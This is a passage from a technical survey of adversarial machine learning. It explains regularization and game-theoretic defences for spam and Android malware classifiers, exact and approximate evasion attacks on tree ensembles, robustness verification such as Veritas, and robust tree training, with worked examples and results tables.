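The theorem pairs each penalty with a type of attack. An $L_2$ penalty protects against changes with a bounded $L_2$ norm. An $L_1$ penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, protects against small changes to all the features at once. An $L_\infty$ penalty, which counts only the largest absolute weight, protects against large changes to a few features.

This can mislead an owner, because an $L_1$ penalty tends to set most weights to zero. The weights (7, 0) and (3.5, 3.5) both have an $L_1$ norm of 7, so an $L_1$ penalty treats them as equally good. But changing one feature by 1 can change the first classifier's score by 7 and the second's by only 3.5. If an owner chooses an $L_1$ penalty to get a short list of telling words, a spammer has only those words to change. An $L_2$ penalty favours the second classifier, whose $L_2$ norm is 4.95 compared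 with 7 for the first, though less strongly than an $L_\infty$ penalty would. Kantchelian and colleagues later measured how much alteration logistic regression withstands with each of the two common penalties.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor suggest choosing the penalty by studying how the data vary, for example by splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. This suits noise, but past data contain little information about an attacker who hasn't yet tried to evade the classifier.

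### Training against deleted features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, considered an attacker who can set up to $K$ features of each input to zero, as when a spammer leaves out incriminating words. How much this hurts depends on the input, because deleting a word that isn't there has no effect. Feature $j$ contributes $y_i w_j x_{ij}$ to the signed score of example $i$, and the worst deletion removes the $K$ largest contributions. If $s_i$ is their sum, training minimizes

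$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_if(x_i)+s_i\big).$$

Suppose four words in a spam email contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2 to its signed score, for a total of 7. Deleting the first two leaves −1, and the email passes. If the contributions had been 2, 2, 2 and 1, the total would also be 7, but deleting any two words would leave at least 3. Training against deletion favours filters that spread the score more evenly across words, as in the second case.

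Searching through all possible deletions during training would be slow. Globerson and Roweis avoid this by writing the sum of the $K$ largest contributions as a minimization over a single number $z$:

$$s_i = \min_z\Big[Kz + \sum_j\max\big(0,\;y_iw_jx_{ij}-z\big)\Big].$$

For the contributions 5, 3, 1 and −2 with $K = 2$, setting $z = 3$ gives 6 + 2 = 8, which is 5 + 3. Training minimizes over the weights and the $z$ values together, which makes it a quadratic program that standard software can solve. The program has roughly one variable for each feature of each training example, so Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand examples with a thousand features, which is far too small for a commercial spam filter.

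On twelve pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit, the new method's error rose more slowly than an ordinary linear SVM's as up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted from the test images. On a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, with 50 training emails, it had a lower error than the SVM even when nothing was deleted. On a collection from one researcher's mailbox, it did better until about 20 of the 185 words were deleted. Beyond that, both methods were wrong about 40% of the time, no better than calling every message legitimate.

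These tests deleted features at random, although the method prepares for the worst deletion. Globerson and Roweis also chose $K$ using separate data with the same number of deletions as the test data, which the owner of a real classifier wouldn't have. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels deleted, the best $K$ was about 25, since random deletions do less harm than chosen ones. The method does nothing specific about added features, such as good words that a spammer adds instead of deleting bad ones, though a filter with more even weights would probably resist that attack somewhat better too.

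### An SVM that expects malicious examples to move

*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) uses the fact that spammers can alter only their own mail. In the earlier example of an SVM that counts links, the nearest legitimate email had 2 links, the nearest spam email had 4, and the boundary was at 3. If the owner expects spammers to remove one link, the nearest spam email is treated as having 3, and the boundary moves to 2.5. The filter now catches the altered spam but also blocks a legitimate email with 3 links.

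The general problem is to minimize

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_if(x_i)+t_i\big),$$

where $t_i$ is zero for a legitimate example, and for a malicious one it is the most score that the attacker can remove. Zhou and colleagues tried two limits on the attacker. In the free-range version, each feature can move a fraction $C_f$ of the way to its lowest or highest possible value. The attacker moves features with positive weights down and features with negative weights up.

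In the restrained version, malicious examples move only towards a target $x^t$, such as the average legitimate example, and they cannot go all the way. Feature $j$ can cover at most this fraction of the distance:

$$C_\xi\left(1 - C_\delta\,\frac{|x^t_j-x_j|}{|x_j|+|x^t_j|}\right).$$

With both constants equal to 1, a feature at 2 can move up to half the distance to a target of 6, or up to 80% of the distance to a target of 3. The limit is stricter for the farther target on the assumption that larger changes are more likely to make a malicious input useless to the attacker. A lower $C_\delta$ or a higher $C_\xi$ represents a more aggressive attacker.

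Zhou and colleagues moved each malicious test example part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one, so the real attack never quite matched the assumed one. The table gives the percentage of pages classified correctly in a set of 350,000 web pages, some of them spam. Each classifier was trained on 1% of the pages, and the restrained runs used $C_\delta = 1$.

| Attacker assumed in training | No attack | Moved 30% | Moved 50% | Moved 70% |
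|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SVM) | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| Free-range, $C_f = 0.1$ | 81.4 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Free-range, $C_f = 0.5$ | 68.4 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| Free-range, $C_f = 0.9$ | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Restrained, $C_\xi = 0.1$ | 87.3 | 82.2 | 69.9 | 55.2 |
| Restrained, $C_\xi = 0.5$ | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
| Restrained, $C_\xi = 0.9$ | 82.2 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 |

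An owner who assumes too strong an attacker can end up with a useless classifier. The constant 60.6% in the fourth row suggests that the SVM assigned every page the same label, which no attack could change. Underestimating the attacker is also risky, since the classifier trained with $C_\xi = 0.1$ was little better than an ordinary SVM against the strongest attack in the table.

In Zhou and colleagues' own results, the stronger settings of the restrained version lower accuracy on these pages by about 2 to 5 percentage points when nobody attacks, although they write that it loses none. The trade-off was better on the 4,601 emails that Globerson and Roweis had used, where the classes are further apart. On those emails, the free-range version with $C_f = 0.5$ lost about one point without an attack, and when spam moved halfway, it scored 83.6%, compared with 74.2% for the ordinary SVM.

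One recommendation is to increase the assumed strength of the attacker until just before accuracy begins to fall. This preserves accuracy, but it bases the assumed strength on how much accuracy the owner is willing to lose, and an attacker may be willing to make larger changes.

### Games in which the attacker has separate goals

The methods so far treat the attacker's gain as the owner's loss. But a spammer wants to make money, which isn't the exact opposite of what a mail provider wants. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, gave the two sides separate costs. The owner chooses the weights $w$, and the senders of mail, treated as one player, turn each training email $x_i$ into $\dot x_i$. Their costs are

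$$\text{owner:}\;\; \sum_i c_i\,\ell_O\big(f(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_O\,\Omega_O(w), \qquad \text{senders:}\;\; \sum_i c'_i\,\ell_S\big(f(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_S\,\Omega_S(x,\dot x).$$

The losses $\ell_O$ and $\ell_S$ measure how bad the filter's answer is for each side, and $c_i$ and $c'_i$ weight the emails by importance. The penalty $\Omega_O$ is ordinary regularization, and $\Omega_S$ penalizes the senders for changing their mail.

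If both sides choose at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues let their game run for many rounds, and it never reached one. It also matters whether a game has only one equilibrium, because if there are several and the owner prepares for one while the senders play another, the result may be arbitrarily bad for both.

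*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave conditions for a single equilibrium, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The 2012 theorem replaces those conditions. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and both sides choose from bounded convex sets. There is exactly one if the two losses also have the same curvature and the penalties are strong enough in combination. The theorem also has a technical condition, which is met if the penalty for changing one email doesn't depend on the others. The hinge loss has a corner, so an SVM needs a smoothed version of it.

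Suppose the owner uses the logistic loss, and the senders, who want all their mail to pass, use the loss $\ln(1+e^{f(\dot x)})$. These losses have the same curvature. If the $n$ emails have equal weights, and the penalties are half the squared length of $w$ and half the total squared change to the emails, the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium when $\rho_O\rho_S$ is at least $1/n$. If the senders' penalty for changing mail becomes ten times weaker, the owner has to regularize ten times as strongly to keep the guarantee.

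One method for finding the equilibrium adds up how much each side could reduce its loss by changing its own choice while the other side's choice stays fixed. The largest possible total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the method searches for the pair of choices that minimizes it. Brückner and colleagues used the theory to build a Nash logistic regression and a Nash SVM, and tested them on several collections of email, including one from a mail provider.

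When the attacker can study the finished filter first, a Stackelberg game is a better model than simultaneous choice. The owner commits to a filter, and the senders respond to it. The owner therefore has to solve a two-level problem like the poisoner's, except that the defender now moves first. Zhou and colleagues note that the Stackelberg model doesn't require a unique equilibrium, although it still assumes rational attackers. Brückner and colleagues consider the model too pessimistic for spam, because mail providers don't publish their filters.

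Both kinds of game need more information than the budget methods, because the owner must know what the attackers want and what each change costs them. In the Nash version, the attackers must also know the owner's costs. If these assumptions are wrong, the equilibrium weights may no longer be the owner's best choice, and the theorem doesn't limit how much worse they might do.

### Bounded weights for Android malware

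Drebin, the detector of malicious Android apps, is a linear SVM whose features record whether an app contains particular permissions, system calls, network addresses and so on. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, secured it with a method that needs less knowledge of the attacker. Changing $K$ of these features can lower the score by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights, which is at most $K$ times the largest one. They therefore limited the weights directly and trained the SVM with one extra condition:

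$$w^{\text{low}}_k\le w_k\le w^{\text{high}}_k \;\text{ for every feature } k.$$

The training algorithm takes a small step down the gradient, then moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest limit. This is nearly as fast as ordinary training, so it works on datasets much too large for the deletion method. Tight limits force the SVM to use many features with similar weights instead of relying on a few. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) notes that the right limits depend on the application. Demontis and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, using a score that combined accuracy on unaltered apps and detection under simulated attacks.

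The experiments used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, with 30,000 of them for training at a time, and kept the 10,000 most informative features out of more than a million. The simulated attacker knew all the weights and changed the features with the largest weights first, but could not remove permissions and other entries from the app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs. The comparison included a detector that averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on random parts of the data and features, which also evens out the weights. Every detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of benign apps.

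The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while the secured SVM's fell to 60% after fifteen. That is 7.5 times as many changes, though Demontis and colleagues describe the improvement as about tenfold. The largest absolute weight was on average 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged SVMs and 0.5 in the secured SVM, so the most damaging single change did a fifth as much harm to the secured SVM as to the ordinary one.

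With no attack, the secured SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary one. The averaged SVMs detected the most, over 96%. A version that used only manifest features, which the attacker could not remove, did significantly worse. Features that resist manipulation are little help if they don't distinguish malware well. The owner also loses the short explanation of each verdict, because each verdict now depends on thousands of features.

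Attackers could evade the ordinary SVM mostly by adding features, but the best attack on the secured SVM was to remove them, because the limits chosen by cross-validation allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of harmlessness. Removing a system call from an app takes careful rewriting, since a single mistake can stop the app from running. Fifteen changes may therefore be harder to make in a working app than in its feature vector.

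Bounding the weights is meant to defend against attackers who want to change few features. An attacker who changes many can make malware look almost identical to benign apps in every feature Drebin records, and Demontis and colleagues accept that no learning algorithm could then tell the two apart. Malware that encrypts its code or downloads it after installation can avoid the analysis altogether, because Drebin examines an app without running it.

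## Finding the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble

The attacks on PDFrate got malicious files past a random forest, but they didn't show how small a change would have been enough. In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues published an attack that finds the misclassified input closest to any given input, and used it to compare tree ensembles with other classifiers.

Trees have no gradient to follow, so the attack works directly with their thresholds and leaves.

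### One tree

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate their method with a single tree and two features:

```
Is x1 below 2?
├─ yes → Is x1 below 1?
│        ├─ yes → −2
│        └─ no  → 1
└─ no  → Is x2 below 1?
         ├─ yes → −1
         └─ no  → 2
```

The input (0, 3) reaches the first leaf and gets a score of −2. The attacker wants a score of at least zero. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. To get into a box with the smallest change, the attacker leaves a feature alone if it is already in the box's range and otherwise moves it to the nearest edge of that range.

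| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value | Nearest such input to (0, 3) | Squared $L_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1 < 1$ | −2 | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 2 | $1 \le x_1 < 2$ | 1 | (1, 3) | 1 |
| 3 | $x_1 \ge 2$, $x_2 < 1$ | −1 | (2, just under 1) | 8 |
| 4 | $x_1 \ge 2$, $x_2 \ge 1$ | 2 | (2, 3) | 4 |

The cheapest evasion moves the first feature from 0 to 1, which raises the score to 1. This is also the smallest change in $L_1$ and $L_\infty$. In $L_0$, moving the feature to 2 is equally good, because either way only one feature changes. (The paper's figure caption gives the third leaf a value of 1, while its formula uses −1. The answer is the same with both, since the second leaf is closer than the third by every distance.)

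*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that one pass through a tree is enough to find the nearest leaf with a different label, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

### Why many trees make the problem hard

With several trees, the attacker needs one leaf from each. The boxes of these leaves must overlap, and their values must add up to a score on the other side of zero. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each has $16^{1000}$ combinations of leaves, but most are impossible because their boxes don't overlap.

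Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a method for solving it could also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C".

The proof turns each clause into a tree that tests the clause's three variables, with a feature above 0.5 standing for "true". The example clause is false only on the path where A is false, B is true and C is false. With $m$ clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value $-m$, and every other leaf has the value 1. An input that satisfies all the clauses gets 1 from each tree, so it scores $m$. If even one clause fails, the score is at most $(m-1) - m = -1$. An input with a positive score is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

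The proof shows that finding any input in the other class, at any distance, is NP-complete, so choosing a different distance measure doesn't remove the difficulty. But the proof uses ensembles constructed to be hard to attack, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles trained on real data may be easy to attack in practice.

The time needed to find an exact answer also depends on the number of features. Chen and colleagues showed that for $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, it grows no faster than $(2Kn)^d$. This bound is polynomial when $d$ is small and fixed, but it is too large to be useful for an image with 784 pixels.

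### The exact attack

Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program with a linear objective and linear constraints, which a standard solver can solve exactly.

Each question in the tree gets a variable $p$, which is 1 if the answer for the altered input is yes and 0 if it is no. Each leaf gets a variable $l$, which is 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. In the example, $p_1$ stands for "$x_1$ is below 2", $p_2$ for "$x_1$ is below 1" and $p_3$ for "$x_2$ is below 1". For the squared $L_2$ distance, the program is

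$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & 4 - 3p_1 - p_2 + 4p_3 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_2 \le p_1 \\
& l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1 \\
& l_1 + l_2 = p_1 = 1 - (l_3 + l_4) \\
& l_1 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_2 \\
& l_3 \le p_3 \le 1 - l_4 \\
& -2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint keeps the answers consistent, because a number below 1 is also below 2. The second allows exactly one leaf. The next three connect the leaves to the answers. At the top of the tree, $p_1$ must be 1 exactly when the input ends up on the "yes" side. The lower questions need only inequalities, because the input may never reach them. The last constraint requires a score of at least zero.

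The objective adds up the smallest squared distance each feature must move. The first feature starts at 0, so this distance is 0 if the feature stays below 1, 1 if it moves to between 1 and 2, and $2^2 = 4$ if it moves to 2 or beyond. The expression $4 - 3p_1 - p_2$ takes exactly these three values. The second feature starts at 3, so the squared distance to bring it below 1 is 4.

If the input is unchanged, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1, so $l_1$ must be 1 and the score is −2, which violates the last constraint. Setting $p_2$ to 0 makes $l_2$ equal to 1 and gives a score of 1, with an objective value of 1. Every other solution has an objective value of at least 4.

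For an ensemble, the program contains these constraints for every tree, and the last constraint adds up the leaf values of all the trees. Trees that contain the same question share one variable for it. Answers to questions about the same feature with different thresholds must be consistent across the ensemble, so that a pixel can't count as dark in one tree and bright in another.

Switching to $L_0$ or $L_1$ changes only the coefficients in the objective. For $L_\infty$, the solver minimizes an extra variable that must be at least as large as the distance each feature moves. The attacker can also add rules about which inputs make sense. For example, if a bank records the purpose of a loan as several yes-or-no features, the program can require exactly one of them to be yes.

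### A faster approximate attack

The exact attack can be slow, so Kantchelian and colleagues also designed a greedy one for the $L_0$ distance. It repeatedly changes the feature that moves the score furthest towards the other class, until the label changes. It can miss the smallest change when two features have an effect only in combination.

The attack, called symbolic prediction, avoids the slow process of testing every possible single-feature change on the whole ensemble. It passes the input down each tree once while allowing one feature to take any value. At each question, it follows every branch the input could reach with at most one feature changed, and abandons the others. At each leaf it reaches, it records which feature has to change, the range of values that would work, and how much the tree's output would change. It then combines the records from all the trees to find the change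 with the largest total effect.

In the one-tree example, the attack starts at (0, 3) and can reach two new leaves by changing one feature. Moving $x_1$ to between 1 and 2 raises the score by 3, and moving it to 2 or more raises it by 4. The attack picks the second move, because the size of a move doesn't matter in $L_0$. It skips the third leaf, which would require changing both features.

Kantchelian and colleagues describe this as an exponential improvement over trying every change separately, but by their formulas the gain is closer to the number of trees. For 1,000 trees with 15 questions each, the method takes about 280 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors.

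### How trees compare with other classifiers

Kantchelian and colleagues measured the robustness of seven classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained on 11,876 MNIST images and tested on 1,990. To get the best possible model of each kind, they tuned the settings on the test images, so the errors in the table are a little too low. The difference between an error of 0.20% and one of 0.25% is a single test image.

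| Classifier | Test error | Attack used |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, $L_1$ penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, $L_2$ penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees of depth up to 22) | 0.20% | exact |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | best effort |
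| SVM with RBF kernel | 0.25% | best effort |

They then took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model, measured in $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. The boosted trees and the random forest were the least robust under all four distances, although they were among the most accurate. The SVM appeared the hardest to fool. Logistic regression was considerably more brittle with an $L_1$ penalty than with an $L_2$ penalty, because the $L_1$ model relies on a few large weights.

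Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, ran the exact attack on another boosted ensemble that distinguishes 2s from 6s, also with 1,000 trees of depth 4. The smallest change that fooled it averaged 0.57 in $L_1$, the same total change in brightness as turning one black pixel slightly lighter than mid-grey.

The comparison with the SVM and the neural network is less certain, because Kantchelian and colleagues had no exact attack for either model. They used gradient descent for $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, and a feature-by-feature search for $L_0$. These attacks can miss smaller changes, so they may make both models look more robust than they are. The finding that trees are less robust than the linear models rests on exact figures, but it comes from one pair of digits and a task in which the attacker can set every pixel independently.

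### Adversarial boosting

The same authors tried to make boosted trees more robust by training them on altered images. Boosting adds one tree at a time, which allows the training set to change along with the model:

1. For each of the 11,876 training images, use the fast attack to change up to 28 pixels so that the current ensemble's signed score is as low as possible.
2. Add the altered images, with their correct labels, to the original ones.
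3. Train the next tree on both.
4. Discard the altered images and repeat.

Kantchelian and colleagues chose 28 pixels because that is the length of the image's diagonal, and changing that many isn't enough to make a 2 look like a 6. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images, but never more than 24,000 images at a time. The trees needed six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error. The final model misclassified 0.20% of the test images, one image fewer than the original boosted trees did.

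The hardened model withstood larger $L_0$ changes than any other model tested, including the SVM. But it was significantly less robust than the original boosted trees in $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. The training images had a few pixels changed by any amount, so training didn't discourage thresholds very close to normal pixel values. That may be why small changes became more effective, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

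Even the $L_0$ result is not exact, so a smaller change might exist. The solver hadn't finished with the hardened model after a day on a six-core computer, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it the fast attack's solution as a starting point and took the best solution it found in an hour. They also say they don't know whether the method would work on other datasets.

### Proving that no small change exists

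If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.1, the smallest change that fools the ensemble is at most 0.1. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Verification proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the label. Together, an attack and a verifier can give upper and lower bounds on the smallest change without computing it exactly.

Chen and colleagues' method starts with an $L_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ and keeps only the leaves that the input can reach within it. If the input is in the negative class, the verifier has to show that no possible combination of these leaves has a positive total. The simplest way is to add up the highest remaining leaf value in each tree. If that total is negative, the input is safe within that budget.

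This is often too pessimistic, because a single input may not be able to reach the highest leaf of every tree. Suppose one tree gives 2 if $x$ is below 3 and −3 otherwise, and another gives −3 if $x$ is below 5 and 2 otherwise. The two highest values add up to 4, but no number is both below 3 and at least 5. The total score is actually −1 when $x$ is below 3, −6 when $x$ is at least 3 but below 5, and −1 when $x$ is at least 5, so it is never positive.

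The verifier therefore merges trees in small groups. It lists the combinations of leaves within each group that can occur together and treats each one as a leaf of a larger tree. It then adds up the highest values again, this time one per group. Merging the groups further gives better bounds but takes more time, and merging everything gives the exact answer. A property of boxes makes this easier: if every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a common region. The verifier never has to test three or more boxes at once. (Circles don't have this property, since three circles can overlap in pairs without having any point in common.)

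Ten rounds of binary search then find the largest budget that the verifier can prove safe. On nine ordinary boosted ensembles, this budget averaged between 66% and 100% of the true smallest change. Chen and colleagues also tried to speed up the exact program by dropping the requirement that variables be whole numbers. That saved little time on the large models, and the bounds were far too low. For ten-digit MNIST, the bound averaged 0.003, compared with a true value of 0.011.

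### Jumping from leaf to leaf

Zhang and colleagues developed a faster attack. Earlier attacks that needed only the classifier's predictions started from a misclassified input and moved along the decision boundary towards the original input. These attacks often got stuck because a tree ensemble's boundary has many corners, and getting around one can require first moving further from the original.

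The new attack also starts from a misclassified input but describes it by the leaf it reaches in each tree. Each combination of leaves defines a box of inputs. At each step, the attack considers combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf, and moves to the one that is closest to the original input and still misclassified. It can jump past a corner because the next box doesn't have to be next to the current point along the boundary. It only has to examine the trees whose thresholds currently stop the input from moving closer, since changing the leaf in any other tree can't help. On MNIST, the attack compared about 368 combinations per step and stopped after about 159 steps. It repeats the search from 20 random starting points and keeps the best result.

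The table compares this attack with the exact one and with the verifier of Chen and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues ran all three on the same boosted ensembles. The table gives average $L_\infty$ changes, on features scaled to between 0 and 1, and the time per input. For tasks with more than two classes, the number of trees counts only those for the two classes involved in an attack.

| Dataset | Trees | Proven safe up to | Smallest change | Found by the fast attack |
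|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.047 (0.9 s) | 0.056 (0.08 s) | 0.059 (0.002 s) |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 0.053 (1.3 s) | 0.065 (29 s) | 0.097 (0.2 s) |
| MNIST, ten digits | 400 | 0.011 (9 s) | 0.014 (6 min) | 0.029 (0.2 s) |
| Forest cover types | 160 | 0.021 (4 s) | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.04 s) |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 0.002 (13 s) | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) |

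On the HIGGS ensemble, the fast attack found changes about as small as the exact attack's in less than a ten-thousandth of the time. On images, its changes were up to about twice as large as necessary. On small models, such as the one for diabetes, the exact attack is quick enough to make an approximation unnecessary.

General-purpose attacks that use only the classifier's answers found larger changes than necessary. Against the ensemble for 2s and 6s, two of these attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, needed average changes of 0.277 and 0.480, which would make the ensemble seem between four and seven times as robust as it is.

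### Searching with an upper limit

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced Veritas, which looks for the highest score that an ensemble can give within a permitted region. It provides a guaranteed bound on that score, which an attack alone doesn't. Unlike a verifier that only gives a bound, it can also show the owner what a successful attack looks like.

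Veritas chooses leaves one tree at a time. For each partial choice, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest value among the still-compatible leaves of each remaining tree. It always extends the partial choice with the highest total. Because this total is never lower than the value of any complete choice that could follow, the first complete choice to come up as the highest is the best possible.

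In the example with two trees, choosing "$x$ below 3" in the first tree gives 2, and the only compatible leaf in the second tree gives −3, for a total of −1. Choosing "$x$ at least 3" gives −3, and the best compatible leaf gives 2, again for a total of −1. After processing just the first tree, Veritas has an upper bound of −1 on the score.

If time runs out, the highest remaining total is still a valid upper limit. Veritas can find complete solutions sooner by giving less weight to the trees it hasn't reached yet, which favours choices that are nearly complete. These solutions may not be the best, but they are real inputs, and any that the ensemble mislabels is an adversarial example.

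Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the merging method on an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5, allowing each method ten seconds per bound. Veritas produced a better bound on the score in all 12,600 calculations. In 59% of them, it reached the merging method's best result more than 1,000 times as fast. The better bounds improved the final robustness figure in only 15.5% of cases, because the merging method's bounds were usually good enough to give the same answer. Veritas could also prove that its figure was the best possible in 99% of cases. On harder random problems, with 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, it found the exact optimum three to five times as often as the merging method.

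Researchers can also use the search to answer other questions about an ensemble. Devos and colleagues trained 100 trees to predict how many views a YouTube video gets from the words in its title and description. Using Veritas, they found that for a video with the words "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" would raise the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude. This resembles finding good words for a spam filter, except that the attacker computes them from the model instead of sending test messages.

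### Attacking thousands of inputs

Model owners often need adversarial examples for thousands of inputs, to measure robustness or to use as training data. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that attacks on the same ensemble keep changing the same few features. On MNIST and on a dataset of spam web pages, more than 90% of the features each changed in at most 5% of the adversarial examples.

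Their method first attacks a few hundred inputs and counts how often each feature changes. For the remaining inputs, it allows changes only to the features that changed most often, on average 19% of all features. With the other features fixed, large parts of the trees become unreachable and can be removed. An adversarial example for the smaller ensemble also works against the full one, because the removed branches can't affect it. If the restricted search fails, an attack on the full ensemble might still succeed. This happened for 6.4% of inputs on average, so a second version searches the full ensemble when the restricted search fails.

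Cascioli and colleagues applied the method to both the exact attack and Veritas. The table shows how long the attacks took for 10,000 inputs before any speed-up.

| Dataset | Boosted trees, exact | Boosted trees, Veritas | Random forest, exact | Random forest, Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 7.7 min | 6 s | 5.6 h | 1.1 min |
| MNIST | 20 min | 1.1 min | 2.7 h | 3.7 min |
| Spam web pages | 24 min | 26 s | over 6 h | 12.5 min |
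| HIGGS | 3.7 h | 1.4 min | over 6 h | 60 min |

The exact attack looked for the smallest change that caused a mistake, while Veritas looked for the most confident mistake among changes up to a fixed size. Restricting the features made the attacks up to 36 times as fast. The version that falls back on the full search was only 1 to about 7 times as fast as the original.

In these tests, random forests took much longer to attack than boosted trees. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite with the exact attack. On forest cover types, it took 72 seconds per input for their random forest and 10 minutes for their boosted trees. The studies used ensembles with different settings, so neither kind seems harder to attack in general.

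The 2016 program was still the most common way to check the robustness of tree ensembles in 2024, according to Cascioli and colleagues. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) used it to attack the best decision tree for each of six datasets, then tried the adversarial examples on other trees that were nearly as good. Trees whose predictions differed more from those of the attacked tree tended to resist the examples better, with a correlation above 0.7 on four of the datasets. An owner could therefore switch to a different tree after an attack and stop many of the existing examples without losing much accuracy. However, an attacker who knew the new tree could compute new examples, which takes only one pass through a single tree.

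## Training trees that resist altered inputs

Kantchelian and colleagues' adversarial boosting made an ensemble harder to fool when changes to the input were measured by one distance, but easier to fool under the others. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest this is because altered images from a late round influence only the trees that follow, so the fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the ensemble. Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed accounting for the attacker whenever the algorithm chooses a split.

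Suppose the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3, and the training set contains six examples:

| Class | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Benign | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Benign | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Malicious | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Malicious | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Malicious | 5.0 | 9.0 |

A threshold of 3.0 on the first feature separates the classes perfectly, so an ordinary tree-learning algorithm chooses it and stops. But an attacker can cause two errors by raising one point's value from 2.9 to 3.2 and lowering another's from 3.1 to 2.8. No other threshold on that feature gives fewer errors under attack.

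A threshold of 4.5 on the second feature misclassifies one benign example. The attacker cannot move any example across this threshold, so the split makes one error with or without an attack. The algorithm can then correct this error by adding a split at 2 on the first feature. The resulting tree classifies all six examples correctly under any attack within the budget.

### Scoring a split by its worst case

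An ordinary algorithm looks for the feature $j$ and threshold $\eta$ with the highest score $S$, such as information gain. Chen and colleagues look for the highest score that remains after the attacker has moved the examples:

$$\max_{j,\,\eta}\;\; \min_{\lVert x'_i - x_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i}\; S(j, \eta; x'_1, \dots, x'_n).$$

Only examples within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can change sides. But 30 such examples allow more than a billion combinations, and the algorithm would have to solve this problem for every possible threshold.

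For a tree that uses information gain, the attacker wants the split to send the same share of each class to the left, because it then gives no information about the class. The algorithm approximates this worst case by moving examples until the two shares are as close as possible. For boosted trees, it checks four cases: no examples move, all the movable examples go left, all go right, or all change sides. It then uses the lowest of the four scores.

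In the six-example table, the worst case is when both movable examples change sides. With other examples, the four cases can miss the worst attack. Suppose three benign examples are safely on the left, three malicious ones are safely on the right, and one more of each is just left of the threshold. Each of the four cases produces one error, but an attacker who moves only the extra benign example across the threshold causes two.

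Chen and colleagues tested the method on the boosted ensemble for handwritten 2s and 6s. The average change needed to fool the ensemble, measured with the exact attack, rose from 0.064 to 0.315 in $L_\infty$. Accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%, although the trees needed six levels instead of four. On the RNA dataset cod-rna, the average change rose from 0.034 to 0.054, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

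### TREANT: attackers with rules and budgets

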